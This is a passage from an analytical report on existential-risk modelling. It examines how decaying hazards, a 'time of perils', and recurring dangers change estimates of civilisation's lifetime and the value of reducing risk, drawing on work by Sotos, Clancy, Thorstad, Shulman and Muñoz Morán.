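Sotos also considers growth in E. If E grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190. He warns that exponential growth gives absurd results over long periods, because E soon exceeds any possible population. The table applies his growth formula to the example, with and without a decline in P.

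| Growth in E | Median lifetime if P is constant | If P halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 693 years | No median; 7% ever end |
| 1% a year | 207 years | No median; 23% ever end |
| 2% a year | 135 years | 270 years |

At 2% growth, the number of actors doubles every 35 years, so the hazard rises even though each actor becomes less dangerous. At 1% growth, most civilisations can still survive for ever, but only if P halves at least every 61 years, instead of every 480.

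In Sotos's model, defence lowers E, because someone whose attack would fail no longer counts towards it. He doubts that defence will ever bring E to zero and keep it there. If a million attacks are possible and each takes a year to defend against, people could be exposed for a million years. Defences also have to reach everyone in time, which requires governments to recognise an attack and act quickly. Some attacks may have no defence. He calls these points speculative.

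The million-year figure assumes that defenders deal with attacks one at a time, but some defences, such as protective equipment, can work against many. The argument still reveals a weakness in the decay term. Suppose defenders close off half of the remaining attacks every 50 years. They need about 1,000 years to get from a million attacks to one. If one open attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, and all the actors can use it, E stays at a million the whole time, even though the number of possible attacks keeps halving. The chance of catastrophe over those 1,000 years is then 63%.

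Sotos argues that letting P vary around its average would only make lifetimes shorter. This is true when P differs between actors in one civilisation, because a single reckless actor can end it, but not when all the actors share the same P and we are unsure of its value. If P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion, the average is still one in a billion, but the median lifetime rises from 693 years to about 1,160. Uncertainty about a hazard lowered the long-run risk in the same way earlier in this report.

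Sotos offers his model as an explanation of why astronomers have found no other civilisations. After 80 median lifetimes, or about 56,000 years in the example, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would remain, and the visible universe contains about 10²⁴ stars. This explanation is very sensitive to decay in the risk. For so few civilisations to survive for ever, the half-life of the risk would have to be about 38,000 years.

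A hazard that declined only to a floor would still eliminate almost all of them eventually, but more slowly. If the hazard halves every 50 years and levels off at a hundredth of its starting value, reducing the survivors to one in 10²⁴ takes about 5.5 million years. Sotos cites estimates that one expanding civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years, so some might spread before the hazard destroyed them.

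### Five dangers in one simulation

*Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long humanity has before it faces each of five dangers: 16 years for a pandemic, 40 for AI, 60 for nuclear war, 193 for climate change and 1,754 for an asteroid impact. The AI and pandemic calculations include no damping term or other allowance for adaptation.

The AI figure is a date for the arrival of a capability, so it contains no yearly chance of catastrophe that a decay term could reduce. Jiang and colleagues had no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate such a chance. They instead extended the past growth of supercomputers until the fastest one matched an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in molecular detail. They note that a thousandfold increase in supercomputer performance once took 11 years and now takes 20, but the 40-year figure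 does not include this slowdown. Including it would move the date later without making the technology safer.

For pandemics, Jiang and colleagues start with the lowest estimate for the first wave of the 1918 influenza, in which each infected person infected 1.03 others on average. They calculate that about 5.7% of the population would catch such a disease. The simulation then compares that share with random numbers, as if it were a probability. A constant 5.7% chance a year gives an average wait of about 17 years, close to the reported 16. But the share of people who catch a disease is not the yearly chance of an outbreak, so the 16-year figure has little value as a forecast. Jiang and colleagues also say that the outbreak need not become a pandemic.

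Decay would hardly change this result. If the 5.7% halved every 50 years, the chance of an outbreak ever happening would still be about 98%, and the median wait would rise only from 12 years to 13. By the rule derived from Sotos's model, the half-life would have to be about 8 years or less to give at least even odds of never having an outbreak.

In the nuclear calculation, any simulated civilisation that lasts 20,000 years counts as permanently safe from nuclear war, but this is far too late to represent adaptation. Although the number of warheads has fallen steeply since 1986, Jiang and colleagues don't project this decline forward. In their simulation, the yearly change averages zero, so arsenals drift up and down at random. Their nuclear hazard depends on the number of warheads, so projecting the decline would have made the hazard decay. In the climate calculation, temperatures keep rising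 without levelling off, so that hazard can only grow.

Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error because, they explain, the design of their algorithms and the lack of information about errors in the data don't allow well-defined ones. The nuclear results show how wide the margins could be. The average survival time ranges from 58 years to more than 18,000, depending on the average power of a warhead and how much explosive power would cause a nuclear winter. The headline figure of 60 years comes from the most pessimistic combination of the two.

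### Weighing a constant danger against the benefits of science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses a more careful model to assess whether faster science does more good than harm if it also means small groups can engineer deadly pandemics sooner. He compares science continuing as normal with all science stopping for a year. The pause leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy, but it also delays the dangerous biotechnology by a year.

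Clancy assumes that a "time of perils" will start in 15 years. From then on, everyone faces an extra yearly chance d of dying in an engineered pandemic. Although he calls it a time of perils, d stays constant in his main model, and only a complete change in the world can end the period. The benefits of science take about 74 years to appear, with 20 years to turn discoveries into technology and 54 to spread it around the world. A year of science then raises incomes by 0.25% and provides a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy.

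He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the danger begins. An extra year of science costs each of them a chance d of losing a lifetime's well-being. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, gaining 0.125% in lifetime well-being from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The extra year is therefore worth having if

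2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

so the *break-even* value of d is about 0.19%. If d is higher, the pause is better.

The full model gives a similar break-even value of d, 0.1545%, roughly equivalent to a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity every six and a half years. If health gains gradually slow down, the break-even value is 0.1315%. Clancy derives two estimates of d from forecasts, 0.0385% and 0.0021%. Both are well below the break-even values, so the benefits of science outweigh the danger if extinction is impossible.

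### Unpredictability is not adaptation

The model's second yearly probability, p, is the chance that the world still resembles the past closely enough for old trends to predict the effects of science. It is easy to mistake for a decay term. Clancy sets p at 98%. The remaining 2% combines a 1.6% yearly chance that AI transforms the world, a 0.08% chance of extinction from causes other than AI, and a 0.3% chance of some other major break in economic growth.

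The chance that old trends still apply after t years is 0.98^t, which is 74% in year 15, when the danger begins, and 22% in year 74, when the benefits begin. Multiplying a constant d by this factor gives the same result as assuming a danger that halves every 34 years.

But anyone still living in a world where the old trends apply faces the full d, even 200 years from now. The factor gives less weight to distant years because a forecaster knows less about them, and it applies to benefits as well as dangers, whereas a decay term would reduce only the danger. The world also isn't necessarily safer once the old trends stop applying, since a nuclear war could be the reason they stopped.

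Unpredictability (a lower p) makes a pause more attractive because the danger comes before the benefits, while decay (a falling d) makes it less attractive.

We can see how much less by letting d halve every 50 years in the simpler version of Clancy's model. The result depends on what starts the decline. If people begin to adapt only when the technology arrives, an extra year of science brings forward the whole curve, including the later, safer years. The break-even value of d on arrival then rises from 0.15% to about 0.36%. If the danger instead falls on a fixed timetable that science doesn't affect, for example because of a treaty, the extra year is one more year near the maximum danger, and the break-even value rises only to about 0.18%.

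### What forecasters expect after 2050

Clancy's estimates of the danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated and forecast long-run risks in 2022. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions he uses. One question was how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts and the yearly risks that Clancy derives from them.

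| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Yearly risk, 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Yearly risk, 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Yearly risk, 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The last figure for experts shows how the conversion works. The experts give a 92% chance of no such pandemic by 2050 and an 89.75% chance of none by 2100. Dividing the second by the first gives a 97.6% chance of none between 2050 and 2100, if none has happened before 2050. A constant risk of 0.05% a year gives the same chance over 50 years.

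The experts' yearly risk falls to a seventh of its earlier level after 2050, but part of this fall has a cause other than decay. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the world, or humanity to die out from something else, before 2100, and Clancy assumes that engineered pandemics can't happen after either event. When he adjusts for this, the experts' yearly risk falls from 0.41% to 0.13%, a half-life of about 20 years. The superforecasters' risk barely falls, from 0.06% to 0.05%.

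Uncertainty about a constant hazard could produce the rest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that engineered pandemics will happen at a rate of 8% a year from 2030, and a 90% chance that they will never happen. This forecaster would give an 8% chance of one by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100, almost the same as the experts' medians. The implied yearly risk falls from about 0.42% before 2050 to 0.04% afterwards, even though the forecaster expects no adaptation, because if such pandemics were going to happen, one would probably have happened by 2050.

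The experts also expect the annual risk of a non-engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from 0.21% to 0.07%. Better general defences or a transformed world could explain both declines. Clancy warns that the changes are small compared with the differences between forecasters. The forecasts also predate several years of rapid progress in AI.

He leaves the decline out of his main model. The yearly risk based on the experts' forecasts jumps from 0.18% to 0.58% around 2037 and stays there, and the risk based on the superforecasters' forecasts doubles to 0.08% around 2038. Keeping the risk high makes science look worse than the forecasts imply, which is a cautious choice for someone who concludes that science is worth it. To calculate d, he assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%.

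### If the danger arrives early, or can't be delayed

The date the danger begins matters less than how the risk changes over time. If the danger would begin next year without an immediate pause in science, the break-even value of d falls from 0.1545% to 0.132%, still more than three times the experts' figure.

A pause in basic science may also come too late to help, because scientists may already have published the discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible, and progress in AI may be all that more people need to use them. If so, a pause would give up the benefits of science without delaying the danger, and no level of d short of certain death would justify it. A high d still makes science less valuable, because fewer people survive to benefit.

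### When everyone could die

The conclusion is much less certain if a pandemic could permanently end civilisation. Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk of 0.0229% from the experts' forecasts in the tournament and 0.00016% from the superforecasters', which is about 140 times lower. He assumes this risk is zero until the dangerous period begins.

With the experts' figures and the more realistic version of health, a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present well-being. A 0.0229% chance of losing the future outweighs that benefit if the future is worth over 95 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years. If incomes grow by 1% a year, the future reaches the 95-year threshold at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, which is higher than many rates governments use for distant benefits. It reaches the 19,000-year threshold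 only if the discount rate is as low as 0.05%.

If extinction risk halves every 50 years after the dangerous technology arrives, the experts' threshold rises from 95 years to about 160. Bringing the whole risk curve forward by a year still matters because Clancy's p allows for old trends ending, in which case a later danger might never arrive. If those trends were certain to continue, the shift would not add to the total extinction risk.

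Science could also cut the danger directly. Clancy calculates that a year of better science would leave total extinction risk unchanged if it permanently lowered the yearly risk by about 2%. In his model, old trends last about 50 years on average, so the extra dangerous year adds about a fiftieth to the total. For comparison, he estimates that a year of science typically lowers ordinary death rates by about 0.26%.

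### Racing to safety

Faster science might lower extinction risk if it ends the danger sooner. Clancy notes that medical research responds quickly to new threats. The budget of the main American funder of infectious disease research grew substantially after AIDS appeared, and again when fear of bioterrorism grew. In the first year of COVID-19, about one in 20 scientific papers concerned the disease, and the number of clinical trials was high even relative to the disease's expected death toll.

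The tournament forecasts also suggest that a smaller engineered pandemic would probably serve as a warning before one that killed everyone. By the experts' figures, about 4% of engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of people would kill everyone, and by the superforecasters' figures, 0.2% would. Survivors of a smaller pandemic could then fund better defences.

This is good evidence that researchers would try to respond, but weaker evidence that the hazard would fall. Sotos's objections still apply, because a new vaccine doesn't protect people until they receive it, and an attacker can choose something it doesn't cover.

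The benefit of faster science also depends on the kind of acceleration. Gaining one extra year of progress before the danger arrives makes the danger begin and end a year earlier, so it lasts just as long, whereas a permanent increase in speed shortens it. Suppose the danger would arrive in 15 years, with the experts' estimate of extinction risk and a 50-year half-life. If making science permanently 10% faster caused the danger to both arrive and decline 10% faster, the total extinction risk would fall from 1.65% to 1.50%.

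Most of that gain disappears once we allow for Clancy's 2% yearly chance that the world changes completely. The chance of extinction before such a change is about 0.50% at normal speed and 0.49% at the faster speed. The dangerous period is shorter at the faster speed, but it also starts earlier, which leaves less time for the world to change first. Clancy therefore says that speeding up to reach safety sooner lowers extinction risk only if such a change isn't too likely.

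He puts the chance that faster science makes extinction substantially more likely at about 6%. He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right about the size of the danger. If they are, he thinks it equally likely that the pace of science still affects when the danger arrives and that it is already too late for the pace to matter. If the pace does matter, he gives even odds that faster science would bring safety sooner.

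He prefers the superforecasters partly because of results from the tournament itself. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an earlier exercise, experts' central forecasts implied nearly three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one occurred.

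If we ignore the cases in which faster science reduces extinction risk, a 6% chance is still enough for the expected loss to outweigh the benefits once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. Clancy declines to make this kind of calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends speeding up science in general and separately funding work that reduces the danger.

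That separate work could make the risk decline sooner without making the danger arrive sooner. In the same example, shortening the half-life from 50 years to 40 with the arrival date unchanged lowers the total extinction risk from 1.65% to 1.32%. After allowing for a possible transformation of the world, the risk falls from 0.50% to 0.45%, so much of the gain remains, unlike the gain from faster science in general.

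## Whether civilisation as a whole becomes safer, and what reducing risk is then worth

Clancy's model follows one danger from the year it arrives, but a long-run model of civilisation has to allow for many.

### Why the total can stay high

In the earlier example, a new technology with a hazard of 0.2% a year arrives every 50 years, and each hazard halves every 50 years. Each technology adds 0.144 to the cumulative hazard, so the average hazard is 0.144/50, or 0.29% a year, as long as new technologies keep arriving. The chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 94%, compared with 13% for the first technology alone.

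In general, the average total hazard is

(arrivals per year) × h₀/λ

where h₀ is each technology's starting hazard and λ is the rate at which it decays. Faster adaptation lowers this average but doesn't make it fall over time. If each hazard halved every 25 years, the average would be 0.14% a year and the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would still be about 76%.

Without decay, the risk would be much higher. The total hazard would rise by 0.2 percentage points with each arrival and reach 4% a year by year 950, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 1 in 1.3 billion.

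### What would make the total fall

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but it keeps drawing and can't put any ball back.

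A decay term describes how dangerous a ball remains after someone has drawn it, and gives no information about the next ball. The total hazard falls only if people draw fewer dangerous balls, if later balls are less dangerous, or if what people learned from earlier balls protects them against later ones.

| Technologies arriving every 50 years | Catastrophe within 1,000 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|
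| All equally dangerous | 94% | 100% |
| No more arrive after the tenth | 76% | 76% |
| Each adds 10% less hazard than the one before | 71% | 76% |
| A tenth of earlier protection carries over | 79% | 88% |
| All earlier protection carries over | 25% | 25% |

Slowing the arrival of new technologies without ever stopping it only postpones catastrophe. If each gap between arrivals is twice as long as the last, only eight technologies arrive in the first 10,000 years, and the chance of catastrophe by then is 68%. But technologies keep arriving after that, and each adds 0.144 to the cumulative hazard.

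Even if only a small part of the protection against one technology carries over to others, it can make a large difference. By year 500, people have halved the first technology's hazard ten times. If a tenth of that protection also works against new technologies, one that arrives in year 500 starts with its hazard already halved once. That much carry-over is enough to leave civilisation a 12% chance of surviving for ever. A lock on a nuclear warhead doesn't protect against other technologies, but good air filters help against almost any airborne pathogen, and a government that has learned to run inspections can use that skill again.

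The order of the draws matters too. If people draw at random, a defence has only an even chance of arriving before the danger it protects against. Research funders can improve those odds by paying for the defence first.

### The idea of a time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today believe that humanity is in a time of perils. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines a version of this view in which the danger lasts for several centuries.

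The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that today's level of risk can't last for many centuries, because people will either reduce it or be destroyed.

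Ord's argument gives a reason to expect the period to be short, but not to expect it to end safely. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. The hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence that risk will fall.

### What reducing risk is worth if the danger stays

Whether risk falls also determines how much it is worth to reduce risk today. Thorstad shows this with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

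v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

or about v/r when r is small. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f · r. Survivors get this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The benefit is therefore

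f · r × v/r = f · v

Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century, or ten years, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When risk is high, the same percentage cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but preventing it saves less, because another is likely to follow soon.

If we compare cuts of one percentage point instead, high risk makes the cut less valuable, because permanently high risk leaves little future to protect. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% is worth five years, while reducing it from 2% to 1% is worth 50. This is Thorstad's main point against the common argument that reducing existential risk is urgent because the risk is so high.

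The model also limits the value of a very small cut in risk. If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, a cut of one trillionth in this century's risk is worth less than one year of one person's life.

Two obvious changes to the model matter less than we might expect. One is to let future centuries become more valuable. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, these multiples become 4.5 and 49,950. Growth therefore greatly strengthens the case for reducing risk, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

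The other change is to assume that today's efforts reduce risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries.

### What a lasting fall changes

The value of reducing risk can become enormous if the danger is temporary. Suppose that risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to s for ever. Nearly all the benefit of a cut this century comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth about

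f · r · (1 − r)^(N − 1) · v(1 − s)/s

If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999, or about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth only ten years if the risk stays at 20%. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10% cut.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
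|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk has a very high value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The lowest level in the table, 0.01% a century, is Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. To get 160 centuries, we therefore have to assume that almost all man-made danger disappears for good.

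The model uses a sudden drop, but the same reasoning works for a gradual decline. If the hazard halves every century, all the later centuries together add as much decaying hazard as the present one. The chance of reaching safety is then the same as with two centuries at full risk, so the 10% cut is again worth about 160 centuries. The cut is worth about 186 centuries if the half-life is 50 years, about 45 if it is 500 years, and about 9 if it is 1,000 years.

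### Two disputes that turn on the later risk

Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this is a reduction in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. A reduction of that size must leave humanity at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving the whole period. If risk is constant, that requires a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many people's estimates for this century.

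The cut in risk that Bostrom describes is much easier to achieve if we live in a time of perils. If people who survive this century have a 50% chance of reaching a safety that lasts the whole billion years, reducing this century's risk by two millionths of a percentage point is enough. Whether the cut is a tiny improvement or a huge one therefore depends on what happens to risk after this century.

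The assumption can also decide whether a programme is good value for money. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%, assuming a population of ten billion that could last a million years. Using the highest of their three estimates of the risk, the programme would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved.

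Thorstad adds other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% a century, and assumes that the spending reduces risk only in this century. The cost then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. But if the total risk falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries, the same programme costs about $0.25 to $1, a thousandth as much.

### Doubts about what would bring the risk down

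Thorstad is answering people who think risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need to explain why risk won't keep rising, let alone why it would fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01% a century. He considers three explanations and finds none strong enough.

**Wisdom.** Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord hopes it will mature, as a person does, and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity would become wiser soon or how that would reduce risk so much. A large country contains at least a twentieth of the world's people, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe as that country does. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, but voters might reject a government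 much more patient than they are.

This objection is strongest when applied to a single virtue. Three independent improvements that each reduced the risk 13-fold would together be enough, but nobody has shown that even one of them is likely to have such a large effect.

In the growth model, richer societies buy more safety. Thorstad objects that this model ties risk to consumption, and he points out that safety research can create new dangers. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord considers this the greater danger.

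**Settling other planets.** Settlements on several planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risk is only a tiny part of Ord's total of 1 in 6. Thorstad thinks a hostile AI system or a group able to infect everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but building them would take many millennia.

One reply is that humanity may need only a modest number of settlements. In the forum discussion of Muñoz Morán's study, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a commenter called Arepo suggests that each new settlement could reduce the risk of extinction by a constant proportion. If each one halved it, 11 settlements would cut the risk from 20% a century to about 0.01%.

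This works only for dangers that strike settlements separately. If 1 in 100 of today's potential catastrophes could reach every settlement, the risk would never fall below 0.2% a century, 20 times the level in the example. Arepo acknowledges this problem and excludes unstoppable AI and technologies that could destroy whole regions of space.

According to *Summary*, the published version of the argument concludes that we probably don't live in a time of perils and that reducing existential risk is one of several competing priorities. But Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by helping a single authority manage every other risk, so his case is incomplete for anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely.

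### Shulman's routes to safety

Shulman's case that risk will approach zero relies partly on AI. Pablo quotes his seven reasons in a forum entry on the time of perils:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Countries outside a nuclear war will be able to survive a nuclear winter.
- Local production will let industry recover from disruption.
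- Settlements in space will survive disasters elsewhere.
- AI systems with the right goals will block those with the wrong ones.
- Advanced technology will allow stable policies, such as treaties that AI systems enforce for billions of years.

These routes differ greatly in how much of today's risk they could remove. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, but only 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Protection from natural disasters and nuclear winter would therefore barely change the total. Even if people eliminated the risks from AI and pandemics, the other and unforeseen man-made dangers in Ord's estimates would leave a risk of about 5% a century. At that level, the future is worth only about 19 centuries.

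The last route matters most because it could also deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In the urn comparison, lasting treaties could stop people from drawing the most dangerous balls, or ensure that a defence is ready when they do. But the same power to enforce a policy for billions of years could also preserve a terrible one. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here, so stability alone would not make civilisation safe.

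Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it settles into a stable situation, which gives it more than one chance to become safe. If the risk is 20% per century and safety arrives after exactly 20 centuries, humanity has only a 1.2% chance of reaching it. If there is instead a 5% chance of reaching safety at the end of each century that humanity survives, the average wait is still 20 centuries, but the chance of reaching safety is about 17%. Because some of the possible waits are short, a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 42 centuries instead of 3.

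Critics can still ask what justifies the 5%. As with Shulman's use of Weitzman's result, the justification has to come from evidence about future defences and institutions.

### Why decay changed so little in one study

Muñoz Morán's 2023 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities includes an explicit decay term. He sets the risk in year t at

r(t) = r₀ · e^(−λt) + r∞

This is this report's general form without the lag, except that r₀ is only the part of the risk that decays, so the starting risk is r₀ + r∞. He compares it with a constant risk and a time of perils. In his example of a time of perils, the risk is 0.2229% a year for 100 years, which gives a 20% chance of extinction over that period. After that, the risk is 0.01% a year.

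He then values cutting the risk by 0.01% of its current level for one year. If every year of civilisation is equally valuable, the cut is worth 0.0000999 years under constant risk, 0.000105 under exponential decay and 0.00177 under a time of perils. Compared with constant risk, exponential decay makes the cut only 5% more valuable, while a time of perils makes it almost 18 times as valuable.

This is because the decay in the study is extremely slow. With a starting risk of 0.2229% a year and a floor near zero, the result of 0.000105 corresponds to a decay rate (λ) of about 0.0001 a year, or a half-life of about 6,900 years. Civilisation would have about 1 chance in 70,000 of surviving until the risk had halved, and about 1 in 5 billion of surviving all the decaying risk.

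The table converts the study's three results into hours of the world's present well-being. It also gives two results for faster decay, calculated with the same starting risk.

| Course of the risk | Value of the one-year cut |
|---|---|
| Constant | 53 minutes |
| Decay in the study, half-life about 6,900 years | 55 minutes |
| Half-life 500 years, floor 0.01% a year | 5 hours |
| Time of perils in the study | 15.5 hours |
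| Half-life 50 years, floor 0.01% a year | 17 hours |

With a half-life of 50 years, decay makes the cut slightly more valuable than the time of perils does. The study therefore shows that adaptation is of little use if it takes many times longer than civilisation is likely to last, not that gradual adaptation matters less than a sudden change.

The floor matters even more once decay is fast. If the floor is one in a million a year instead of 0.01%, the cut in the last row is worth about 69 days. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one commenter objects that a permanent risk of 0.01% a year practically rules out a civilisation lasting millions of years. Muñoz Morán replies that a civilisation facing this risk still has a 99% chance of surviving each century, and that he has no strong intuition about whether risk will rise or fall over the coming centuries. He agrees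 that a much lower floor might be more realistic.

The expected value of the future can be infinite if the risk has no floor. Muñoz Morán proves that the value is finite in his scenarios if the risk settles at any level above zero, but the proof fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero. Humanity then has some chance of surviving for ever, and an endless series of equally valuable years has infinite total value. Physical limits, such as the amount of matter people can reach, may prevent this. Even so, a modeller who sets the floor to zero has largely determined how much reducing risk is worth before estimating what any programme would achieve.

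### If future years are worth more

If the value of the future grows over time, the worth of cutting risk depends even more on whether the danger is temporary or lasting. Muñoz Morán includes a case in which value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. The same one-year cut in risk is then worth 0.067 years under constant risk, 0.112 years under his slow decay and 10,900 years under a time of perils.

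Even if a time of perils is very unlikely, it could account for most of the expected value of reducing risk. In the cubic case, a one in 100,000 chance of a time of perils contributes about 0.11 years to the expected value, more than the whole value under constant risk. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* therefore overstates its case when it concludes that, because all these values are finite, a minuscule credence in one scenario won't overshadow the others.

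Someone could still reject the larger number. Value might stop growing much sooner. In another of the study's cases, where it does, the time of perils makes the cut only 48 times as valuable as under constant risk. Some people also think it is unreasonable to base decisions on such small chances of such large benefits.

### Dangers that return

Humanity might survive one dangerous period and later enter another. Muñoz Morán calls such periods *great filters* and treats the time of perils as the case with only one. In his example with two filters, 500 safer years separate two dangerous centuries, and a long safer period follows. The one-year cut is then worth 0.00146 years, about 18% less than with a single filter.

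One more filter makes little difference because humanity still has about an 80% chance of getting through it. An endless series of filters would matter much more. If a century with a 20% risk returned after every 500 safer years, the cut in risk would be worth only about four hours instead of 15.5. The same problem arises when new technologies keep arriving, because people can become safer after each one and still have only a short expected future.

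### How long a reduction lasts

A policy's effects may also wear off before the danger ends. Muñoz Morán calls how long an action reduces risk its *persistence*. In the time of perils with constant value, a cut in risk that lasts 50 years is worth about 50 times as much as one that lasts a year. But one that lasts 500 years is worth only 2.3 times as much as one that lasts 50, because most of the extra years come after the dangerous century ends.

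If the danger returns, a long-lasting cut in risk is worth more. A cut that lasts 2,000 years is worth 0.38 years with two filters and 0.31 with one, because it also helps people survive the second filter. But brief cuts are worth less when there is another filter ahead.

Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years. Political and technological changes can undo them, and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later. A law that limits computing power for AI might last only until the next election, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Arepo names two possible exceptions, AI that acts in humanity's interests and permanent settlements on other planets. Muñoz Morán accepts that either could reduce risk for a long time, but doubts that any single project would bring either of them much closer.

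### Surviving until adaptation, or building it

These results imply different priorities for people who expect adaptation and people who don't. Suppose the risk is 20% a century and will fall to 0.01% after two centuries whatever anyone does now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 160 centuries. Bringing the safe period forward by 11 years, if that were possible, would be worth about the same. The main task is to survive until the risk falls, so temporary measures such as a crisis hotline or a short pause can be extremely valuable even if their effects end long before the danger does.

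If the risk will instead stay at 20% unless someone permanently reduces it, the same 10% cut is worth only ten years. A project with a 1% chance of lowering the risk to 0.01% after this century is worth 80 centuries, or 800 times as much. The task is then to build the adaptation itself, for example by developing defences that work against many technologies and creating institutions that can control new ones.

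Someone who is unsure whether safety is coming has reason to do both. If there is a 10% chance that it is coming anyway, the temporary cut is worth about 16 centuries, and almost all of that value comes from this possibility. But safety may be coming only because other people are working on it, and it won't come if everyone leaves that work to others.
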